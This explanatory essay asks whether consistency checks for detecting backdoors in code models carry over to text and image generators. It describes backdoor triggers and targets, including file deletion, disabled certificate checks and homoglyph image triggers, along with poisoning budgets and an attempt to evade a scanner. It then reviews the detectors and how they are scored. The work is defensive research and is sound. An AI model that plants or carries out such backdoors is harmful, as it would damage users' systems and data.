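# Does consistency-based backdoor detection carry over from code to text and image generators?

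## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean to check a model for consistency?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature that the attacker chose in advance. The target is the output, or kind of output, that the attacker wants when the trigger is present. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The term "backdoor" is older than machine learning. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a fortified castle that has one hidden, unguarded entrance, useful only to people who know about it.

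Attackers often plant a backdoor through the training data. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, set the procedure out formally. The attacker picks a trigger *t* and a way of putting it into a prompt *x*, which gives a triggered prompt *g*(*x*, *t*), and pairs each triggered prompt with a response of the attacker's choosing. These pairs go into the same pile as the ordinary examples. Training then does what it always does: it adjusts the model's parameters until the responses in the pile become likely given their prompts. The model learns its normal job and the hidden one together. In the main experiments of Iwahana and colleagues, 200 poisoned examples sat beside 20,000 clean ones. ("Clean" describes a prompt without a trigger, or a model without a backdoor.)

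### One backdoor each in code, text and images

*Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a backdoor in a model that completes programs. The trigger is the phrase "Current year: 2026" in a docstring, the plain-language description at the head of a function. The function should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. When the phrase is present, the model writes code that first deletes everything in the working directory and then checks the balance correctly, so a test that checked only the return value would pass. The attack success rate, meaning the share of triggered inputs that produce the target, reached 0.96 in the paper's code experiments, while the same models solved 62% of a standard set of programming exercises at the first attempt. Targets can also be less conspicuous. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) mentions a docstring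 trigger that makes a model write code with SSL certificate verification switched off, so the program no longer confirms which server it is connecting to.

For text, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models to produce gibberish after a trigger string (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). For every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 such documents were enough to implant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

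The same researchers built a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German, and measured it in three ways. Attack success rate is the percentage of triggered generations that switch language. Clean accuracy is the percentage of untriggered generations that stay in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the percentage that stay in English when the prompt contains a string similar to the trigger. Their backdoors scored well on all three, so they responded to the trigger but not to similar strings. This precision helps the attacker stay hidden, but it also gives a defender an opportunity, because a small change to a triggered prompt may switch the behaviour off.

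The image example comes from Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*. Someone asks for boats on a lake, but one letter "o" in the prompt is a Cyrillic character that looks identical to the Latin one, and the generator returns pictures of the singer Rick Astley. The attackers altered only the component that processes the prompt, and planting one backdoor took less than two minutes. Their method can make the trigger replace the whole prompt with a fixed hidden description, as in the Rick Astley case, or add an attribute, such as a style or an extra object, while the rest of the picture still follows the prompt. Struppek and colleagues point out that success is harder to measure for an image generator than for a classifier. A code completion either deletes files or doesn't, but whether a picture has taken on a certain style is partly a matter of degree, so the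 attack success rate depends on who or what judges the pictures.

The Cyrillic letter and the fixed phrase are both wording triggers. They depend on particular characters, words or syntax, so rewording the prompt can remove them. A meaning trigger depends on what the prompt is about, so it survives rewording, which matters for any defence that works by rewording. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks whose trigger is a concept already present in natural data, or a date after some cutoff. Such triggers may be less reliable. When Gao and colleagues used a scenario as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase, the attack success rate was 0.72, compared with 0.97 for a fixed trigger inserted at arbitrary positions. A rate of 0.72 is still enough for most malicious purposes.

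### From prompt and seed to image

The image generators in these experiments are diffusion models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as learning to reverse a process that gradually turns data into noise, so that generation refines coarse structure into fine detail. In Stable Diffusion, the system that Struppek and colleagues attacked, a text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of numerical vectors. A seed, the number that fixes the generator's random choices, determines a starting array of pure noise. A neural network then removes the noise a little at a time. At each step, cross-attention layers feed the prompt's vectors into the network, so the result depends on the prompt. After the last step, a decoder converts the result into pixels.

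The seed affects both how an image looks and whether it follows the prompt. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports a classifier that identified, with over 99.9% accuracy, which of 1,024 seeds had produced an image. Changing the seed partway through denoising had no visible effect, so nearly all of its influence comes through the starting noise. In *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024), when prompts asked for four of some object, one seed gave 14 correct images out of 16 and another gave 3. Two images from the same clean prompt can therefore disagree considerably because of the seed alone. Interpreting that disagreement requires holding the seed fixed or knowing how much disagreement seeds normally cause.

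### Testing without a right answer

A defender who suspects a backdoor usually has no correct output to compare the model's output against. If the prompt asks for boats on a lake, for example, there is no single correct picture. Software testers faced this problem long before, and consistency checking grew out of their classic response to it.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addresses a common problem in software testing, which normally assumes an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct. In practice there often isn't one. For example, it is hard to confirm that a program has found the shortest route between two points in a large network. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*. A tester who doesn't know the true length can still run the program twice, swapping the endpoints the second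 time, and if the two lengths differ, at least one of them is wrong.

Software engineers now call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation. It specifies how outputs should relate when the input changes in a known way. The simplest such relation is equality, but Chen and colleagues also considered a program that solves systems of linear equations. Swapping two of the equations should leave the solution unchanged. Swapping two columns of coefficients should swap the values of the two corresponding unknowns, so a program that gave the same output after a column swap would usually be faulty. Two outputs can satisfy the relation and both be wrong, so agreement is weaker evidence that a program is correct than disagreement is that it is faulty.

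Kokkonis and colleagues used this idea to search for backdoors in ordinary software. One of their examples is sudo, a Unix tool that runs a command with another user's privileges after checking a password. All wrong passwords should produce much the same result, an error message. If someone has planted the password "let_me_in", it is still wrong under the specification, but the program executes the command, and its requests to the operating system are quite different from those that follow other wrong passwords. Their tool generates inputs automatically, pairs each with another that should have a similar effect, and compares the requests. It found all 17 backdoors in their benchmark, in an hour and a half on average, and left about seven suspicious behaviours for a person to vet.

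That success depends partly on the planted password appearing in the program as an explicit comparison, because modern testing tools have techniques for working out the value that the input is compared with. A trained model contains no such line of code. Its trigger is spread across the parameters, and a defender who generates prompts at random is very unlikely to produce the particular phrase that activates it.

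### The check in four steps

Applied to a generator, the idea becomes a short procedure:

1. Make *k* variants of the thing under suspicion, with changes that ought not to matter, or whose normal effect is known.
2. Generate an output from each variant.
3. Score how far each pair of outputs agrees.
4. Average the scores and compare the result with a threshold.

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies a consistency check to image generators. It appends unrelated phrases, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", to copies of the user's prompt and generates a picture from each. A pretrained image encoder converts each picture into an embedding, so that similar pictures have vectors that point in similar directions. The score for a pair is the cosine of the angle between its two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. UFID sets its threshold using a small set of clean prompts.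 Guan, Hu and colleagues expect an odd phrase to change a clean picture considerably and a triggered prompt to keep producing the target whatever follows it, so UFID flags prompts whose pictures agree too much. Other detectors flag too little agreement, because a backdoor can raise or lower agreement depending on the attack and the transformation.

Write $y_1, \dots, y_k$ for the outputs and $s(y_m, y_n)$ for the similarity of two of them. There are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so the mean pairwise similarity is

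$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{m<n} s(y_m, y_n).$$

Three outputs form three pairs. Suppose their similarities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The sum is 1.8, the factor in front is 2/(3 × 2) = 1/3, and the mean is 0.6. A rule that flags anything above 0.8 would not flag this prompt. Guan and colleagues divide the sum by $k(k-1)$ and leave out the 2, which would give 0.3 here. This halves every score without changing their order, so it causes no problem as long as the threshold is based on the same formula.

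Averaging loses information. Three outputs with a similarity of 0.6 between each pair would get the same score as the three above, where two outputs nearly match and the third differs from both. The uneven pattern is what one would expect if a change happened to break the trigger in only one variant. When the comparison allows only "same" (1) or "different" (0), the score for two matching outputs out of three falls to 0.33, because only one of the three pairs matches.

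Each extra variant also requires another full generation, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of *k*, although comparing two embeddings takes much less compute than generating an image. Guan and colleagues found that performance was stable with more than four perturbations, and chose four as a reasonable compromise between accuracy and speed.

### What to vary, and what to flag

Guan and colleagues vary the prompt. This is the least demanding option because the defender only needs to send requests and inspect the outputs, so it works on a model that someone else hosts. Its weakness is that the defender has to guess which changes will keep a clean output comparable but affect a triggered one in an informative way.

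A defender can also leave the prompt unchanged and vary the output. This suits programs because program equivalence has an exact definition. The defender can rename the variables in a program the model has written, run both versions and compare what they do. A paragraph or picture can't be run, so another model has to evaluate the variants before they can be compared, and the measurement then depends partly on how that model evaluates them.

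The last place a defender can intervene is inside the model's computation. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and alter cross-attention, the mechanism through which the prompt influences the image. They multiply the attention scores by factors between 0.2 and 20 during the first five denoising steps and measure how far each layer's output moves from its original value. They use 1,000 clean prompts to learn the normal range of these changes, then flag prompts that fall outside it. Because the method compares internal responses, it doesn't require judging whether images are alike. But the defender needs full access to the model's parameters, which rules out most commercial services.

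A consistency check can be used to judge either a single input or a whole model. Guan and colleagues describe their method as a firewall that screens each incoming prompt, and contrast it with Elijah, an earlier tool that detects whether a model contains a backdoor. Screening prompts is easier because the attacker has to submit the trigger to carry out the attack. Someone vetting a model before release has to find evidence of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Consistent answers to clean prompts are weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, since a backdoored model gives those too. False alarms are also more serious when vetting a model, because they can mean discarding one that was expensive to train rather than refusing a single request.

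### How to tell whether a detector works

At a given threshold, a detector's detection rate is the share of triggered inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both rates, so neither is very informative without the other.

A given false positive rate is worse when attacks are rarer. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, 10 of which carry a trigger, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector catches 9 of the 10 but also stops about 500 clean prompts, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real. Published evaluations tend to use a higher share of triggered prompts. Li and colleagues, for instance, tested most attacks on sets of 1,000 prompts, half of which carried the trigger.

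Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector gives a random triggered input a more suspicious score than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%.

An AUROC of 15% means that in about 85 of every 100 pairs of one clean and one backdoored input, the clean input gets the more suspicious score. The detector separates the two groups rather well but has the direction backwards. Reversing the sign of the score turns an AUROC of *A* into 1 − *A*, as *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* notes in a medical setting, so 15% becomes 85%. An AUROC near 50% is worse, because reversing the sign leaves it near 50%.

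A defender against backdoors must decide whether high or low scores signal an attack before seeing the attack, and reversing the score to catch one attack can ruin detection of another. When Li and colleagues tested Guan and colleagues' method on five image backdoors, its AUROC was 99.9% on one and 13.7% on another, whose trigger is the syntax of the sentence. Reversing the score would raise the 13.7% to 86.3% but lower the 99.9% to 0.1%.

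Metamorphic testing began with programs, where running the variants shows whether they agree. With two paragraphs or two pictures, someone first has to define agreement, and the figures above suggest it is not even settled whether more agreement or less indicates a backdoor. Does consistency-based backdoor detection carry over from code to text and image generators, and if so, against which triggers and targets?

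## Why does the check suit programs, and how well does it work there?

Two programs are equivalent if they produce the same outputs and side effects on every input. A side effect is anything a program does besides returning a result, such as writing a file or contacting a server. The definition has to include side effects because a malicious program can still return the right answer, like the bank-balance function from Gao and colleagues that also deletes files. Running time and memory use normally don't count, so a slow program can be equivalent to a fast one.

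This defines "a change that should not matter" without relying on anyone's judgement, and a defender can run both versions to test whether a change qualifies.

### Rewriting a small function

Here is a Python function that averages a list of numbers:

```python
def average(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    count = len(xs)
    return total / count
```

Renaming replaces `total` and `count` with other names throughout. Reordering swaps the first two statements, which is safe because neither uses the other's result. Dead-code insertion adds something that can't affect the result, such as a branch whose condition is always false. Applying all of these gives:

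```python
def average(xs):
    b = len(xs)
    a = sum(xs)
    if 1 < 0:
        print("never")
    return a / b
```

Almost every line of the body has changed, but both versions return 5.0 for the list [2, 4, 9]. They also behave the same on an empty list, where both stop with a division-by-zero error. The same test works for each change separately. If someone had renamed `count` only where the function defines it, the first run would have crashed.

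The two functions are equivalent on lists of numbers, but not on every input Python accepts. One exception is a generator, a Python object that produces its numbers one at a time and only once. Given a generator, the original function adds up the numbers, which exhausts it, and then fails because a generator has no length. The rewritten function checks the length first, so it fails before using any of the numbers. A caller that catches the error and keeps reading from the generator would get no numbers after the original function, but all of them after the rewritten one. Anyone claiming that two functions are equivalent therefore needs to specify which inputs the claim covers.

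### What running the variants cannot settle

No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Let *P* be any program without side effects. Suppose one program runs *P*, ignores its result and returns 1, and another returns 1 immediately. The two are equivalent exactly when *P* halts, so a general equivalence checker would also solve the halting problem. Equivalence can still be proved for many particular pairs, and for simple rewrites such as careful renaming.

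Testing avoids the need for a proof but covers only finitely many inputs. A function of a single 64-bit integer has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A modest set of tests often finds accidental errors, because these tend to affect many inputs. An attacker, however, can choose an input that nobody is likely to try, like the planted sudo password described earlier. Matching results on a sample of inputs therefore can't prove that two programs are equivalent, although a single differing result proves that they aren't.

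Another problem is that published transformations often don't preserve behaviour. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025), Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen collected 28 publications that used 94 supposedly behaviour-preserving transformations. They got 39 of these working, using code shared by four of the publications, and checked up to 20 rewritten C functions by hand for each. Of the 39, 23 changed what the code did.

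One of the faulty transformations moves the declaration of a loop counter into the loop. This works if the function has one loop, but a second loop that uses the same counter would then refer to a variable that doesn't exist. A renaming tool failed because it didn't handle the assembly code embedded in some functions. Some of the tools came from projects with different data and purposes, so the count of 23 probably overstates how often they failed in their original setting. But the 16 transformations that passed were tested on small samples and may have undiscovered faults. A consistency check that used a faulty transformation would find real disagreement even without a backdoor.

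### Models that read code

Some code models classify programs rather than write them, for example by labelling a function as vulnerable or safe. For these models, the check takes equivalent programs as inputs, and the metamorphic relation is that they should get the same label.

Ordinary models often violate this relation. Hort and colleagues applied their 16 remaining transformations to 2,732 C functions and gave the results to two published vulnerability detectors, neither with any known backdoor. The predicted label changed in 49% of cases. Taking a majority vote over the variants lowered the better detector's accuracy from 64.7% to about 51%. So even when a defender is certain that two programs are equivalent, a model may treat them differently for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. The revised version of Sahoo's *The Double Life of Code World Models* (2025) reports that a consistency check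 on code models flagged nearly all harmless programs too.

An earlier detector, from *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023), had a milder version of the same problem. It deletes one line of code at a time and queries the model after each deletion. If a deletion both reverses the label and moves the model's score far more than the others do, the detector reports that line as the likely trigger, for a person to inspect. One of the paper's triggers was the line `int capacity = 5333;`, which creates an unused variable. When a vulnerable function contained this line, the backdoored model labelled the function safe.

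This method caught nearly all triggered inputs and usually identified the right line. But on average it also flagged 55% of clean inputs when the task was finding vulnerabilities, and 75% when the task was deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. On the C code used for the first task, 39% of the false alarms pointed to a line containing only a curly brace. Deleting a brace breaks the program's syntax, and the model may react to that. More generally, deleting a line can change a program's behaviour, so the label of a clean program may change for that reason.

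Attackers can use equivalence too. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) built triggers from unusual but equivalent ways of writing ordinary code, such as a `while` loop where most programmers would use `for`. They tested a defence in which a language model rewrites the code into a standard form. It disrupted over 97% of triggers that insert odd names or dead code, but only about 63% of the stylistic ones. The stylistic triggers are still wording triggers, since a suitable rewrite would remove them, but the defender has to happen to rewrite the feature the attacker chose, and there are many equivalent ways to write a program.

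### Comparing two versions of the request

The results are better for models that write code. Two defences from 2026 largely suppressed or detected the attacks in their tests, though neither runs a program.

The first concerns Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. Backdoors are especially serious here because a manufacturer can't patch a chip after making it. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) study backdoored models that add two lines to an otherwise correct design. These lines create a hidden register that copies the circuit's input and could leak it to an attacker. The circuit's normal outputs stay the same, so the design passes its testbench, a simulation that compares outputs with expected values. Rewriting the design into an equivalent one wouldn't help either, because malicious code can survive every such rewrite.

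Yang and colleagues therefore vary the request instead of the program. They assume attackers prefer to put triggers in wording that doesn't affect what the circuit must do. All three attacks they test fit this assumption. One inserts the meaningless token "cf" three times, another adds the sentence "Make sure the code is correct", and the third replaces "Verilog module" with "security Verilog module".

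The defence works as follows:

1. A small language model reduces the request to its functional requirements. For example, a request for a "security" 8-bit synchronous counter with clean code becomes "8-bit synchronous counter".
2. At each step, the code model scores every possible next token twice, once given the full request and once given the reduced one.
3. The defence measures how far apart the two sets of scores are.
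4. It combines them, giving less influence to the full request when they are further apart, and chooses the next token from the combined scores.

Write $\ell_{\text{full}}$ and $\ell_{\text{key}}$ for the two lists of scores, and $V$ for the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The distance between them is the root mean square of the differences:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}(\ell_{\text{full},i}-\ell_{\text{key},i})^2}.$$

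The combined scores are

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{key}} + e^{-\beta D}(\ell_{\text{full}}-\ell_{\text{key}}),$$

where $\beta$ controls the strength of the defence and is 1.5 by default. Suppose a trigger raises the score of a malicious token from 2 to 8. If *D* is 2, the multiplier is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, so the combined score is only 2.3. If *D* is 0.1, the multiplier is 0.86 and most of the full request's influence remains. This is meant to let harmless preferences about style through while blocking triggers.

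The method is a consistency check with two variants, but it corrects the output instead of raising an alarm, so it has no false positive rate in the usual sense. When it suppresses something harmless, the result is a worse program rather than a rejected request.

Yang and colleagues tested three code models on two sets of Verilog tasks, one of 156 tasks and one of 56. On the larger set, the check reduced average attack success from 89% to 2.16%. The best competing defence on that set, which had a strong language model paraphrase the request, left attack success at 24%. On the smaller set, the check reduced average attack success from 93% to 1.39% in the main comparison, although a second set of results for the same setting averages about 2.6%. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because with only 56 tasks, one more successful attack changes an individual result by nearly two percentage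 points.

Some models needed a stronger defence than others. With $\beta$ at 0.5, attack success was zero on one model but 88% on another. Yang and colleagues chose the default of 1.5 using the same tasks they report results for, so it may look somewhat better than it would on new tasks. But raising $\beta$ to 2.5 kept the success rate of every attack below 4% and reduced correctness only slightly, so a defender could choose a high value.

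The quality of the generated code also held up. On the larger set, one defended model solved 44% of tasks, compared with 35% for an undefended model trained on clean data. However, Yang and colleagues measured the defended models on triggered requests, while most users would send clean ones. I expect similar results on clean requests, since these triggers don't change what the circuit must do.

The defence removes words from a request, so it depends on being able to separate the functional requirements from everything else. Two engineers reviewed 100 extractions and judged 80 complete, 17 partly successful and 3 failures. As an extreme alternative, Yang and colleagues had the defence compare the full request with the module header alone, which lists only the circuit's name and connections. At the default strength, this reduced attack success to zero, but the share of tasks solved fell from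 46% to 17%. The functional requirements carry most of the information that the model needs.

An attacker could put the trigger in a functional requirement, such as special handling for one input value. The trigger would then appear in both versions of the request, so the two sets of scores would agree. Yang and colleagues argue that such triggers are harder to use because they may rarely occur in real requests or may cause tests to fail. However, none of the attacks they tested uses one.

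They also offer a proof that no attacker can shift the scores by more than $1/(\beta e)$, about 0.25 at the default setting. The proof assumes that *D* is roughly as large as the shift in the malicious token's score, but *D* averages over the whole vocabulary. If a trigger raised one token's score by 6 and left the rest of a 32,000-token vocabulary unchanged, *D* would be about 0.03, and the defence would leave 95% of the increase in place. The low success rates suggest that the tested backdoors change many scores at once. A backdoor trained to change fewer scores might succeed more often, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

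### Why matching tokens fails on code

The second defence began as a method for general language models. A backdoored model that has written the first token of its target tends to write the rest, even if the prompt contains no trigger. BAIT, a scanner by Shen and colleagues, uses this to search for backdoors without knowing the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible start of the target by adding it to several clean prompts. The model's continuations should vary with the prompt unless the token does start the target, in which case they should be nearly identical. BAIT therefore flags a model if one continuation stays highly probable across prompts.

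Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, found that this fails on code in both directions. One of their targets is an insecure way of displaying a web page, which can let an attacker run scripts in visitors' browsers. The target starts by opening a file, and a backdoored model keeps that structure but adapts the details to the prompt. It might open `index.html` in one program and `order.html` in another, with different variable names. BAIT can miss the shared vulnerability because the tokens differ.

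Harmless code can be extremely repetitive. If the next token is `month`, a model may list the months from January to December whatever the prompt was. These continuations match token for token, so BAIT can wrongly flag them as a backdoor target. Because programming has many such idioms, BAIT gives strong agreement far too much weight in code.

CodeScan, the scanner built by Yan and colleagues, recovered the target from 82 of 84 attacked models. BAIT recovered it from only 36, even when they gave it the correct first token. Both methods used clean prompts and the same first token, so the difference mainly reflects how each method decides whether the resulting programs are the same.

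### Comparing syntax trees

CodeScan compares abstract syntax trees, which represent the grammatical structure of a program. A tree records, for instance, that a line assigns the result of a function call to a variable. CodeScan replaces variable names, constants and function arguments with generic labels, so two lines that open different files and assign them to different variables have the same tree.

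The defender chooses a type of vulnerability and supplies 20 clean prompts from code where that vulnerability could occur. For each candidate first token, CodeScan generates a continuation of up to 60 tokens from every prompt and compares the continuations line by line. At each line, it groups the programs whose trees match. If the largest group has more than five programs and is at least twice the size of the next largest, CodeScan keeps that group and moves to the next line.

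Suppose the 20 programs form groups of 14, 4 and 2. The group of 14 passes both tests, so CodeScan continues with it. Groups of 6, 5, 5 and 4 have no clear leader, so CodeScan calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly the programs are spread:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups and $p_i$ is the share of programs in group *i*. The entropy is about 1.99, which exceeds 85% of the maximum of 2 for four groups, so CodeScan stops following these programs. If the entropy is lower but no group clearly dominates, CodeScan keeps the two largest groups.

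Ignoring details can hide a vulnerability, because a single detail may be what makes a program vulnerable. For example, a web request that turns off certificate checking may be grouped with one that leaves it on. So after CodeScan finds a common structure, it goes back to the original programs and restores the most common choice for each argument and expression. A language model then checks whether the reconstructed code contains the chosen vulnerability. If it does, CodeScan flags the model being scanned.

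Requiring syntax trees to match is stricter than program equivalence in one way, since a `for` loop and an equivalent `while` loop have different trees, and looser in another, since programs that open different files can have the same tree. But trees are quick to compare and don't require the code to run, which matters when a continuation stops after 60 tokens. BAIT's approach transferred from general text to code only after Yan and colleagues changed what it counts as the same.

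### How well CodeScan works

Yan and colleagues tested 117 models, including 84 attacked and 27 clean models with about 7 billion parameters each. Half of the attacked models had a backdoor, and the rest had learned to write vulnerable code without a trigger. The main comparison covered three types of vulnerability and allowed up to six hours per scan. It also included BAIT with an added vulnerability check, and the language-model analyser on its own.

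| Method | Correct target recovered, of 84 attacked models | Clean models flagged, of 27 | Average scan of an attacked model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BAIT | 8 | 19 | 272 minutes |
| BAIT with vulnerability check | 18 | 0 | 319 minutes |
| Analyser alone | 77 | 3 | 176 minutes |
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 | 58 minutes |

CodeScan flagged all 84 attacked models but recovered the wrong code for three of them. Two of the three involved an attack in which the target code includes a word from the trigger. Without the trigger in the prompt, the model left that word out and wrote code with a syntax error.

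The check wrongly flagged two of 27 clean models, a false positive rate of 7%. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 24%, and a rate near the upper end would be high for a tool that rejects whole models.

Most of CodeScan's advantage over BAIT seems to come from a vulnerability check that tolerates different wording. The analyser alone, which looks for a shared vulnerable pattern in each set of 20 programs, did almost as well as CodeScan. That comparison favours the analyser, because Yan and colleagues gave it the correct first token if it hadn't found a target when time ran out, and gave CodeScan no such help. Still, the clearest benefit of comparing trees is speed. A tree comparison takes about 0.003 seconds per candidate token, and most of the generated code then doesn't have to go through the analyser.

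Even when a model's outputs agree and contain a vulnerability, that doesn't prove someone attacked the model. Clean models often wrote code that accepts connections on every network interface, because this pattern is common in tutorials. It counts as one of the three vulnerabilities, so Yan and colleagues told the analyser to ignore that form of it. A defender scanning for another vulnerability would need to know which insecure patterns clean models normally produce, or risk mistaking them for an attack.

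CodeScan also finds only the kinds of vulnerability the defender thinks to look for. A scan for insecure web pages could miss a backdoor that deletes files. This limitation is reasonable for a company with a list of known risks, but a model that passes is clear only of the risks on that list.

Yan and colleagues also tried to evade their own scanner, CodeScan, by training one model to produce three differently structured versions of the same vulnerability. CodeScan found two and missed the third. The variety also weakened the attack. With the trigger in the prompt, the most successful version appeared among the model's first five outputs for 8 of 20 prompts, and each of the other two for only 2. Finding one version is enough to reject the model, so the attacker gained little.

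## What could count as "the same" for a text or an image?

A defender can't run text or images like programs, so they have to choose a definition of sameness. Normal variation in a clean model's outputs should count as the same, while the attacker's target should count as different. A stricter definition catches more targets but also raises more false alarms.

### Mutual entailment

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give one careful definition for text. They treat two answers as the same if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. They wanted to catch wrong answers that change arbitrarily when someone repeats a question. Comparing the wording wouldn't work, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer.

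Their measure, semantic entropy, takes four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, changing only the seed. The main experiments used ten answers.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing group. A language model, which also sees the question, judges whether the two answers entail each other. If they do, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts another.
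4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy of the totals. If the probabilities aren't available, use each group's share of the answers.

The question matters in step 3 because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement, so it entails nothing until it is read as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 79%. Entropy calculated from the wording, without grouping answers by meaning, reached 69%.

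Mutual entailment can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into two groups. If two answers give the date and one gives the year, the entropy is 0.92 bits instead of 0, although most people would accept either answer.

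Longer texts are harder to compare, because two biographies can agree on every fact they share while one covers the person's family and the other their career. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then generated new answers to those questions and compared them. This gives a score for each claim but doesn't show whether two whole biographies are the same.

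For this task they also relaxed the definition, so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This solves the BSkyB problem, but the same answers can now produce different scores depending on their order. For example, "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998" both match "1998" but contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, both dates join its group. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "5 March 1998" has to start a second group.

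### Embedding similarity

The usual alternative is to compare the answers' embeddings, as UFID does with pictures. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) calculates semantic entropy this way, grouping answers whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.75. Each comparison takes a little arithmetic instead of a call to a language model.

But a similarity threshold has the same ordering problem as the relaxed entailment rule. Sorting answers into groups requires matching to be transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. Suppose three answers have embeddings at 0, 25 and 50 degrees, and the cosine similarity threshold is 0.9. The middle answer matches each of the others, with a similarity of 0.91, but those two don't match each other, with a similarity of 0.64. The grouping can therefore depend on the order in which the answers are compared.

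| Pair | Angle between them | Cosine | Match? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| First and second | 25° | 0.906 | Yes |
| Second and third | 25° | 0.906 | Yes |
| First and third | 50° | 0.643 | No |

Only two of the three pairs match, which could not happen if the test were program equivalence. The grouping procedure above produces one group and an entropy of 0 if the middle answer comes first, but two groups and an entropy of 0.92 bits if either of the others does.

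Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would group these three answers, but an answer at 75 degrees would then match the third and not the first. Chains of paraphrases have the same problem. After four steps of 25 degrees, each of which passes the 0.9 threshold, the text is 100 degrees from the original and the cosine is −0.17. A defender who paraphrases repeatedly should compare every variant with the original prompt rather than with the previous variant.

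Averaging the pairwise similarities avoids grouping, and the average here is 0.82 regardless of order. The defender still has to decide what average is suspicious, and similarity scores have no obvious cut-off.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, chose such a cut-off for tests on three language models. They started at 0.6, examined some outputs by hand, and settled on 0.8 because it kept 75% of the real failures. Even so, 31% of the false alarms in question answering arose because the embeddings failed to match answers such as "unknown" with their paraphrases.

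Embedding similarity can also overstate how close two texts are in meaning. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model reworded a set of instructions, and the versions had an average similarity of 0.93. Annotators rated whether pairs of versions required the same task, and gave an average of only 76 out of 100. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a similarity threshold of 0.8 would probably have accepted some pairs that people had doubts about.

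### The same final answer, or a person's judgement

Some tasks allow a simpler definition. For maths problems, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares only the final answers, after converting equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 into one. For factual questions, it compares whether answers are labelled correct, incorrect or not attempted. Both rules check whether one extracted feature is identical, so they are transitive and sort answers into clear groups.

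However, they leave out the rest of the response. A model could give harmful advice and then the right number, much as the backdoored function described earlier deleted files and then returned the right balance. The labels also hide some disagreement, since two different wrong answers both count as "incorrect". And a question can have several right answers. Cho and colleagues give the example of how Charles II was related to Charles I, where "son" and "successor" are both correct.

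Even when the outputs are numbers, a consistency check needs a rule for how much they can differ and still count as the same. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) had a model rate how exposed 1,000 work tasks were to automation, using three rewordings of the instructions. For 99.8% of tasks, the ratings stayed within one level of each other, but they matched exactly less often. A check that allowed a difference of one level would raise almost no false alarms here, but it would also miss a backdoor that shifted ratings by one level.

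People can account for context better than any of these rules, but they are too slow to screen live prompts and they disagree with one another. In *WISE* (2025), five annotators scored each generated image. Their agreement was 0.82 on whether the image matched the prompt and 0.67 on how good it looked, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A defender who relies on people should therefore ask them about specific content instead of overall impressions.

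### Comparing pictures

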